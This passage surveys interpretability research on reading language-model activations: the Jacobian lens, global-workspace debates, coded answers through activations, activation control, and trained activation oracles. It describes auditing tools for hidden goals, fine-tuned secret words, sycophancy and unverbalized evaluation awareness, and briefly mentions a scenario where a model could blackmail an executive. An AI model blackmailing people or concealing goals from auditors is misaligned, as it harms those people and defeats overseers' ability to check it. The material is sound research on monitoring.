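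The sports question has the same weakness as Lindsey's example of the model pushed towards the word "love". It already calls for the name of a sport, so a push towards "rugby" is enough to complete the sentence. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a lens vector simply makes the model blurt out the word. They told the model that somebody might have injected a thought, and started its reply with a claim that it had detected one. Without any injection, the model was most likely to name "elephant", a word that the lens had already picked up while the model was reading the question. When they added the "lightning" vector throughout the question, the model named lightning instead, and didn't write the word any earlier in its reply.

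This worked for most of the 100 concepts they tried. It depended on a small set of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that copy lens vectors most strongly and accurately, the model named the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not reduce the rate. The experiment shows only which concept the model names, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection themselves. It does not test whether the model notices an injection, which was the question in Lindsey's study.

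### How much of this is true by construction

The lens picks out directions that make a model say particular words, so adding the "rugby" vector should make the model more likely to say "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link with verbal report is expected by construction. Anthropic adds that if the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere, editing it would not change the answer. Editing it does change the answer, so the J-space is not merely a record. But the model might still keep its choice somewhere else, with the push towards "rugby" overriding it just before the answer.

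The clamping control doesn't settle this either. The researchers held the lens coordinate for "rugby" fixed at every layer, including those near the end of the model, where it is almost the same thing as the score for answering "rugby". This would tend to block that answer no matter where the model had stored its choice.

The more convincing reply comes from cases where the swapped word is not the answer. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is not in the prompt, and the model answers 8. When "ant" is swapped in for "spider", the model answers 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

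Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. This suggests that the "spider" vector doesn't work simply by containing some "8", since both swaps should then start to work at the same depth. The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split these too. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% with the intermediate word clamped. This control is much more informative than the one in the sports experiment because the clamped word is not the answer. The J-space part again held only roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

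Lens vectors don't affect everything the model does with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked what the language was, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, its answer was Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. If the swap had overwritten the model's information about the language, the continuation should have changed too.

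A similar experiment used the length of a line of text, which a model must track to know where to break the line. While the model was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The answer therefore came from a different representation of the length than the one the model used to break lines. As a self-report, "46" is accurate and depends on an internal state, but the question itself brought that state into the J-space.

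### What the lens misses

Most of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions like the spider one fell to near zero. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior could become so practiced that it runs without the J-space, and then the lens would not reveal it.

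The lens is also an approximation, because J describes the effect of very small changes, averaged over many texts, whereas a swap is a large change in one text. In a test of 192 swaps, such as France for China in questions about capitals and currencies, 76 gave the matching answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps of number words never worked. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words don't closely match how it represents them. Nanda expects such errors to do more harm in swaps than in reading, because a swap writes the lens vector's error into the model along with the vector.

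Even a good reading only lists concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", that may all be active. The lens doesn't show how they relate to one another. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or something they fail to recognize.

The lens also has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it shows up as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word and stop just before it, and averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. The vector for a word w is

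t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word and μ the average over all the words. Σ measures how the activations vary together, and multiplying by its inverse plays down directions in which they vary a great deal anyway. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

With vectors for about 12,700 common words, the template lens read "blackmail" directly. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Swapping first fragments such as "tch" never did this. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, and somebody must choose its vocabulary in advance. An experimental "oracle lens" avoids the fixed vocabulary by using a model trained to propose whole phrases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, it produced "expose his affair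 and" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after a similar adjustment for how they vary together.

### Replication on an open model

Nearly all these results come from Anthropic's own models. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 passages. Swapping items the model was about to name had what they call a "weak but positive" effect. They also reproduced the results for words in other languages and misspelled words, but not for planned rhymes or arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to mistakes in their setup or to Qwen being a weaker model.

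The two-step questions are the most troubling case. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate word. We would expect this if "Paris" were roughly "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, because pushing on "France" would then also push on "Paris" without a second step of reasoning. The timing evidence from Claude counts against this explanation in Claude, but the Qwen result doesn't support the claim that models reason through lens vectors. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. He still believes that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful, imperfect access to it. He would use the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behavior and would want other methods to confirm them.

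In the work on Qwen, the lens also showed single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" at ambiguous sentences. After "the drummer boy marched in line" and an unexpected line break, these tokens appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". They largely disappeared when the researchers added text that made the genre clear. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar states but no single tokens for them, which would make the states hard to see.

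### The comparison with the human global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these processors, so that we can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), cognitive neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They see a close parallel with the brain's workspace in the J-space's small capacity, in the many uses a model can make of one lens vector, and in the division between flexible reasoning and routine processing. The model can also bring a concept into the J-space when told to hold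 it in mind.

In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. The Anthropic team later tested for something like it by blending the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth, it settled on one country or the other, even when the blend was balanced. The J-space part of the activation settled somewhat sooner, but the rest settled too, so the switch is not unique to the J-space.

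Dehaene and Naccache expect the human workspace to rely on dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its numbers with everything else the model represents. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, but a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can loop only by writing a token and reading it back. Claude also has no body and forms no lasting memories from a conversation.

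Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, are more cautious about the word "workspace". In their invited commentary, they agree that some representations are privileged, in that the model can report them and reason with them. But separate mechanisms might make some of these representations available for arithmetic and others for fiction. A workspace would need shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how information gets into the J-space.

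The model's feed-forward layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens is designed to select vectors with large effects on what follows, so their wide influence may only reflect how the researchers found them. They find the specialized attention heads more suggestive but still inconclusive. If there is one workspace, evidence that a model reports countries faithfully gives an operator some reason to trust its reports on other subjects, but if there is a loose collection of mechanisms, each kind of report would need its own test.

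None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of information is just having it available in this way, and that Claude has much of what this requires. Butlin and colleagues treat experience as a separate question and are highly uncertain about the answer.

Dehaene and Naccache also see a similarity between what people and models fail to report. People can describe slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well, but they often make up explanations for the rest of what their minds do. Claude's story about carrying the 1 seems to them to be the same kind of failure, but they add that researchers have not yet documented it well enough to be sure.

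## Asking a model to answer through its activations

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way for a model to answer questions through its activations instead of in words. An operator with access to the activations asks a yes-or-no question and tells the model to think about baseball if the answer is yes and soccer if it is no. The operator then checks which sport the activations represent. Greenblatt suggested looking at which neurons fire or, in models built from many sub-networks called experts, which experts become active. The operator could also use concept vectors or the Jacobian lens for this check.

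He is mainly thinking of conversations about a model's welfare, and about deals in which a developer offers a model something in return for cooperation. Training rewards and penalizes what a model writes, so its written answers on these subjects may be little more than trained habits. Training has not targeted its activations in the same way, so an answer given through them might avoid those habits. The operator could also read the answer back to the model, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. This might help convince the model that the conversation isn't another training exercise.

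Greenblatt adds that a language model may not be a single coherent entity, even within one conversation, so whatever answers through the activations might differ from whatever controls the words. He thinks the exchange would still be worthwhile, but he wouldn't treat its answers as truer than the written ones. He would take coherent answers as evidence that the model has some sort of inner world and, on some accounts, that it is conscious. A failure to get coherent answers would be harder to interpret, because a model might form preferences only over the course of writing many tokens.

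Training a model on words also changes its activations. This weakens the case for reading answers from activations, because those answers could be the trained ones in another form. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens even in uninterrupted conversations.

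### Holding a concept in mind while writing something else

The proposal requires a model that can hold a concept in mind on request without revealing it in its text. Lindsey tested this by asking Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence aligned with the concept vector for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. The difference was much smaller or absent when the prompts were only remarks, "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums".

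In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation faded to its normal level by the final layer, but in the older Claude 3 models it was still present there. Lindsey likens its presence in the final layer to an impulse to say the word.

Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism. Attention already carries information about earlier words forward to some extent, and the instruction may mark the coming sentence as one where it should carry more about "aquariums". Models probably developed this mechanism to handle requests to talk about a topic, and it may not require introspection. Greenblatt's proposal doesn't depend on introspection either, since a code can carry an answer whether or not the model observes its own activations.

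Gurnee and colleagues ran similar tests with the Jacobian lens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. The arithmetic test comes closest to what Greenblatt wants, because "seven" was not in the prompt and the model had to work it out and represent it while writing something unrelated.

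Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never reached the top of the lens. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. People asked not to think of a white bear have the same trouble. Mentioning a concept could bring it into the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Any prompt that explains the baseball and soccer code has to mention both, so the operator can't take the appearance of "baseball" as a yes.

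### How well the signal can be read

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) repeated Lindsey's copying task on 25 open models. Nearly all could strengthen a concept on request, and most could set it to roughly the right level when asked to think "at intensity 3 out of 4". For each concept, the researchers compared the average strength with and without the instruction, in units of its normal variation between sentences. The difference was 14 units in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.8 in GPT-OSS 20B. The method picks the most favorable layer, so a value as low as 0.8 may mean very little.

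Kowalski and colleagues found that larger models did not do better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest overall score for control, and newer models in the same family often scored lower than older ones. But in the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the effect tended to grow with size. Kowalski and colleagues also found that "do not think about" usually returned the concept to about its normal level, with little sign of the white bear effect. The two groups measured different things, and Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may now exercise control in ways their measure doesn't detect, such as through the J-space. Because results vary between models, an operator would have to test the particular model they use.

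Thirteen models had a Jacobian lens. In nine of them, the concept was among the lens's top ten words in 76 to 99% of "think about" trials, again using the best layer for each concept. The signal was strongest in the second half of the layers and on punctuation and words like "the", perhaps because the model has fewer other things to represent there. Models could concentrate a concept near the end of the sentence fairly well, but none could confine it to a chosen layer.

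Gemma 3 27B could also hold a concept while factoring polynomials. The effect shrank as the problems got harder. On the hardest ones, where the model got only 11% right, the effect was no longer clearly different from zero. A model might therefore have more trouble holding a code while it works on a difficult question.

The text can also reveal the concept. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, a 2026 paper, models told to avoid a concept rarely named it, but their writing still moved slightly towards it in meaning. Having the model copy a fixed sentence prevents this.

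### Learning from labels computed from activations

In neurofeedback, people watch a signal computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to Llama and Qwen models. The researchers showed a model a series of sentences about moral or immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1. They chose a direction in the model's activation space and based each label on how far the model's activations for that sentence extended along it.

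Models learned to predict the label of a new sentence, and improved with more examples. They did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and worst with directions along which the activations varied little. They could also write a new sentence that moved their activations towards a requested label. When the researchers supplied the sentence instead, models could still shift their activations, but by much less. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space.

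However, the examples may reveal the answer. If kind sentences are all labeled 1, a model can write another kind sentence without access to its activations, as Aoki and colleagues point out. They add that even when the researchers supply the sentence, the activations may reflect a kind sentence the model had planned to write. They therefore removed the examples and had models repeat one sentence for 50 turns, showing them only a score after each turn without telling them what it measured. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the activations or the model's description of the sentence shifted significantly in the rewarded direction, but all the shifts were small.

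Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested the objection directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026). When models could write freely, some moved their own scores by as much as 24 points on a 100-point scale. But another model of similar skill moved those models' scores about as far when it wrote the sentences and saw the scores. With a fixed sentence, only three of ten models showed any control. Their scores were 0.4 to 1.8 points higher when trying to raise them than when trying to lower them.

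These results are less discouraging for Greenblatt's proposal than they look, because the models had to discover an unnamed target by trial and error. His proposal names the target in plain words, as Lindsey and Kowalski and colleagues did when they found much larger effects. A word that the model planned to write but didn't would also work as a code, though that objection matters for showing that models can sense their own activations. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence on that question. Changing a model's internal state also changed its answers in a version of the label-prediction task.

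### A yes/no protocol

Existing experiments suggest how an operator could put the proposal into practice:

1. Choose two codes that the model represents about equally strongly and that have nothing to do with the questions. Baseball and soccer are a reasonable pair, because subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what sports have in common. A third code for "I'd rather not answer" would keep refusals from looking like noise.

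2. Explain the codes, ask the question, and have the model copy a neutral sentence while thinking about its answer. Discard the trial if the copy is wrong. Measure how much more strongly the activations on the copied sentence represent baseball than soccer, and call the difference d.

3. Calibrate the reader on questions with known answers, such as whether Paris is in France, using as many with the answer yes as no. Set the threshold on half of these questions and measure the error rate on the other half.

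4. Ask every question twice, swapping the codes the second time. Vary the order in which the prompt mentions them as well.

5. Run controls that explain the codes but ask no question, and controls that ask the question but explain no codes.

Swapping removes any pull towards one of the codes. Suppose the question is whether Babe Ruth, the baseball player, is dead. Say that his name adds 3 units of baseball whatever the answer, and that a yes adds 2 units of whichever code stands for yes (all these numbers are invented). When baseball means yes, d₁ = 3 + 2 = 5. When baseball means no, d₂ = 3 − 2 = 1. Both readings favor baseball, so on their own they would count as a yes and a no. But

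(d₁ − d₂)/2 = 2

recovers the answer, and its positive sign means yes. Baldelli and colleagues used the same logic when they compared attempts to raise a score with attempts to lower it, since anything that affects both equally cancels out.

Swapping doesn't remove a general preference for yes, so calibration and the controls without a question are necessary. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered YES every time and so got exactly half the questions right. But its internal preference for YES over NO was larger when YES was correct, so a better threshold would have recovered many of the right answers.

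The researchers found a verdict in that model's computation that its answers concealed, but the model wasn't sending anyone a message. An operator who looked for "yes" and "no" in the lens could also find a verdict the model wasn't trying to communicate. Baseball has no connection with "yes" until the operator explains the code, so a reliable coded answer shows that the model used the explanation.

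### How many repeats an answer needs

Suppose calibration shows that one pair of swapped trials gives the right answer 80% of the time. The operator could repeat the pair and go with the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority of n pairs is wrong is

Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where e is the error rate of one pair and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The table gives the result for two invented error rates.

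| Number of pairs | Majority wrong if e = 20% | Majority wrong if e = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% |
| 13 | 0.7% | 22.9% |

With the better reader, 13 pairs, or 26 trials, bring the error below 1%. The worse one needs more than 130 pairs.

An odd number of votes always produces a majority, even if the model is ignoring the question, so the operator should require more than a bare majority. If at least 16 of 21 pairs must agree, random readings would produce an answer only 2.7% of the time, while a reader with 80% accuracy on each pair would produce an answer 77% of the time.

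Repeating an identical prompt adds no information when the model runs without randomness, because the activations will be the same. The operator has to vary the copied sentence, the wording and the codes. Even then, some errors will recur across the variations. If the model misunderstands 5% of questions however the operator phrases them, no number of repeats will bring the error rate below 5%.

### What a coded answer would show

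As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the full protocol. In the copying experiments, the prompt names the concept to think about, so a clear signal shows that the model can follow the instruction. The tests of intensity and timing show that it has some control over its activations. The model doesn't choose between two codes based on its answer to a question in any of these experiments.

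Even a successful trial with questions about Paris wouldn't show that the model can answer sincerely about itself. The operator knows where Paris is, but has no such knowledge to check an answer about whether the model wants to continue a task. The model could work out what a helpful assistant would say and then think about baseball to signal "yes", just as it could write the word. An error rate measured on geography questions therefore doesn't carry over to questions about welfare.

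Researchers could narrow this gap by asking about a state they had set themselves. For example, they could inject a concept in some trials and ask the model to answer in code whether an unexpected thought is present. If the coded answers tracked the injections, they would be grounded in at least one kind of internal state. Preferences are harder to test this way, because nobody knows how to set one and confirm that it was set. Researchers could compare the coded answer with the written one, but agreement might mean only that training shaped both. Consistent disagreement, even after all the controls, would be evidence that the two channels draw on different computations, but researchers still wouldn't know which answer to believe.

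## Training a model to answer questions about activations

An operator can also give a model's activations to a second language model and ask what they contain. The first model is called the target, and the second, which answers in text, is called the verbalizer. The target doesn't need to learn a code or cooperate in any way.

If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the target's activations have as many numbers as the verbalizer's embeddings, so a program can put an activation in the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's embedding. Given the prompt "[X] Please repeat the previous message", with an activation replacing [X], the verbalizer may write out what the activation represents.

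### The untrained verbalizers of 2024

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used prompts like this one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without training it for the task. One difficulty is that a language model tends to keep writing. Suppose it describes an activation as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might represent all of this, or it might represent only Mount Everest, and the model added the rest because people often write such things about the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word tᵢ of a description:

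relevance(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

The second probability comes from a run without the activation. A word that is just as likely in that run scores zero.

They also asked the verbalizer which of two states an object in a text-based game was in. It was right roughly 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about half for guessing. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier of activations, had similar accuracy when trained on 100 labeled examples.

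*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) varied the prompt to suit the question. For example, to test whether a country's capital can be recovered from the country's activation, it put the activation in place of X in "The capital of X is". It also generated descriptions of a model's activations at successive layers as the model read the last word of "Alexander the Great". The descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great.

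The verbalizer's layers after the insertion can add information that the activation didn't contain. If the verbalizer answers "Paris", the activation may have contained Paris, or it may have contained only France and the later layers supplied the capital.

### Training on questions and answers

Untrained verbalizers are brittle because activations from the middle of a model differ from the embeddings it normally receives. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained a copy of Llama-3-8B to answer questions about the original's activations. In one example, the original model's prompt is "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The verbalizer receives the activations and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and is trained to answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1 wrote the instructions, conversations and questions for the 16,732 examples.

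If the verbalizer always received the activations for the whole prompt, it could learn to copy the word "pirate" from them. Pan and colleagues therefore often withheld the instruction's activations and supplied only those for the text after it, which still contain traces of the instruction because of attention. The activations come from layer 15 of the target and enter the verbalizer at layer 0, so all of the verbalizer's layers can process them.

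In one test, the target played a famous scientist, and the verbalizer was given only activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 then tried to pick the scientist from a list of 25. It was right 18.7 percentage points more often when given the verbalizer's answers than when given the full text of the conversations. On questions about well-known facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, the verbalizer scored 38.2 points higher than Patchscopes.

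An operator can use the same verbalizer to change the target model. The operator chooses an answer to a question about an activation, then computes which changes in the target would make the verbalizer more likely to give that answer. Pan and colleagues used this method to make Llama's writing more positive or negative.

Nobody has a list of what each activation contains, so the training answers describe the instruction, on the assumption that the activations reflect it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach the verbalizer to make things up. It is also uncertain whether the verbalizer's skill carries over to unfamiliar activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge.

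### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train verbalizers that could answer questions very different from those in their training. A prompt for one of their oracles looks like this:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation, here from layer 18 of the target. At layer 1 of the oracle, the program changes the vector h at each placeholder to

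h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the target's activation. This is the formula for injecting a concept vector with the strength α set to 1. Dividing by ‖v‖ means that only the direction of the activation reaches the oracle, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent size. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h at this layer instead of adding to it, the activations grew about 100,000-fold in length during training.

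They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the target's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Classifying a text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Predicting the surrounding text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? |

Any text can supply examples of the last task, because the text contains the answers. Training the open models changes only a small set of added weights. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, training took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

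### Secrets and added traits

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could identify information that fine-tuning had added to a target model but that appeared nowhere in its text. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones.

One test uses the game Taboo, in which a player hints at a word without saying it. Earlier researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to do this, each with its own secret word, such as "moon". Karvonen and colleagues told a copy to reveal its word, recorded its activations, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the target followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared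 with 52% for the best earlier activation method, but prompting the target to complete a phrase like "The secret is" worked better than either.

They also fine-tuned models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations. An AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuned model had learned. The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, such as finance, but didn't detect that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

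More varied training helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, training on all three tasks gave the best result. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on two different sets of 400,000 examples each. The model trained on the set that included text prediction did better on most measures, although that set had fewer question-answering examples. Training on the full set of one million examples produced better results still.

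### Does the answer come from the target?

A verbalizer can answer many questions correctly without revealing anything about the target. If the input mentions LeBron James and the question is which sport he plays, the verbalizer only needs to recover the name, because it learned in its own training that he plays basketball.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with the factual questions on which LatentQA had beaten Patchscopes. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama the input text and the question, but no activations. It answered 64% correctly, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer, while Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral, another open model, the scores were 68% from the text alone, 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes. A high score on these questions is therefore not enough to show that the verbalizers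 used what the target knew, though they may have.

Li and colleagues next checked whether the activations contain enough of the input text to explain the verbalizer's success. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This approach averaged 64% on the six sets of questions, compared with 61% for the LatentQA verbalizer reading the same layer. The verbalizer could therefore have worked by recovering the text, a shortcut called text inversion.

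For a stricter test, the researchers invented people and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. In the first version, a person's name was a clue to details such as their country and favorite food, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the details so that names no longer predicted them, and accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In the third version, the names and details were all made up, and the verbalizer got every question wrong, although the target had learned the facts.

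The researchers then also trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts. Its scores averaged 24% when the target had been trained on them too, and 27% when it had not. If the verbalizer's answers had come from the target's activations, the second score should have been close to zero. The two set-ups differ somewhat, and guessing accounts for some of both scores because each question had at most ten possible answers, but training the target on the facts made no visible difference.

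### What a fair test needs

Li and colleagues recommend asking about things that only the target has learned, for instance through fine-tuning or from more recent training data. One can also find inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers, and test whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. A fair test also needs comparison runs in which the verbalizer gets the text without the activations, or gets neither.

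The first version of their work appeared three months before Activation Oracles, in which Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the test with shuffled biographies. Their oracles for three open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right, but the more varied training made no clear difference to its score.

Taboo is stronger evidence that the oracles read something from the target. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that without the activations, an oracle's input is identical for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Their four oracles, tested on 6,000 samples each, named the right word in 22 to 43% of cases. They couldn't have found the word just by recovering the target's input text, because the word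 isn't in it.

### Trying to use the oracles

Researchers who tried the released oracles on safety-related tasks found them much less useful than the Taboo results suggest. About half the answers were too vague to check. When asked to predict the result of a calculation, an oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. They also took neutral phrases such as "No, because it's a" from a model's work on two versions of a problem, one complete and one with a vital fact missing. The words were the same, so only the activations could show which version the model was working on. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

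The oracle did better when researchers injected a weak "pirate" vector into the target model. It detected a change before another language model could detect any in the target's text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the failures came from how researchers had scored the answers. Oracles built from Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. When asked whether a response was sycophantic (told users what they wanted to hear), the original oracle was right exactly half the time. But when a sycophantic response was compared with a non-sycophantic one, both picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher score relative to "No" for the sycophantic one 83% of the time. The oracle had picked up information that its answers didn't show, as had the small model that always answered YES.

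Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the target's activations on the first part. This trains the oracle to predict what the target will do next rather than recover what the target has just read. They also used text written by the target, supplied activations from five neighboring layers and doubled the injection strength.

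Together the changes raised the score on AObench, Bauer and colleagues' new benchmark, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles did noticeably better on an AObench test that uses identical words in different contexts. The new questions contributed the largest single gain. However, the researchers call the improvement in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers expect better results from natural language autoencoders, which check a description by turning it back into an activation.

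Giving the oracle more activations also improves its answers. When asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it did better than a model that had read only the text.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce hallucination by making text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and another answers questions from the reconstruction. This makes invented details easier to catch, but the answers are mostly about the input, which the operator usually already has.

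Asking an oracle to rate its confidence doesn't help identify its correct answers. Torrielli and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 100, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 nearly every time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong. Repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree is more informative. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the Taboo answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases met this threshold.

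If the auditor has a list of possible answers, the best method is to compare the probabilities the oracle assigns to each one. This raised accuracy on Taboo to between 53 and 65% across the four oracles, because it excluded generic words like "secret". However, an auditor looking for a hidden goal usually doesn't have a list of possible answers.

Questions with two possible answers avoid this problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It compares the scores of the two words and averages over both word orders, in case the oracle favors the word mentioned last. Oracle designs are still changing. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target, with each layer's activations entering at the oracle's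 corresponding layer.

### Whose report it is

A verbalizer built from a copy of the target still runs a separate computation, with its own prompt and training. The target may have been writing a joke when it produced the activation, for example, and it never received the question the verbalizer answers.

Anthropic describes how an oracle's answers can mislead. The target's activations might encode several facts about a user without the target having inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where users come from could infer this from those facts. Its answer would be correct about the user and would depend on the target's activations, but it would be wrong about what the target had inferred.

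Using a copy makes this harder to detect, because the copy shares most of the target's knowledge. But a verbalizer built from a different model may not be able to read the activations at all. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored 0% on questions about currencies, while a copy of Llama scored 79%.

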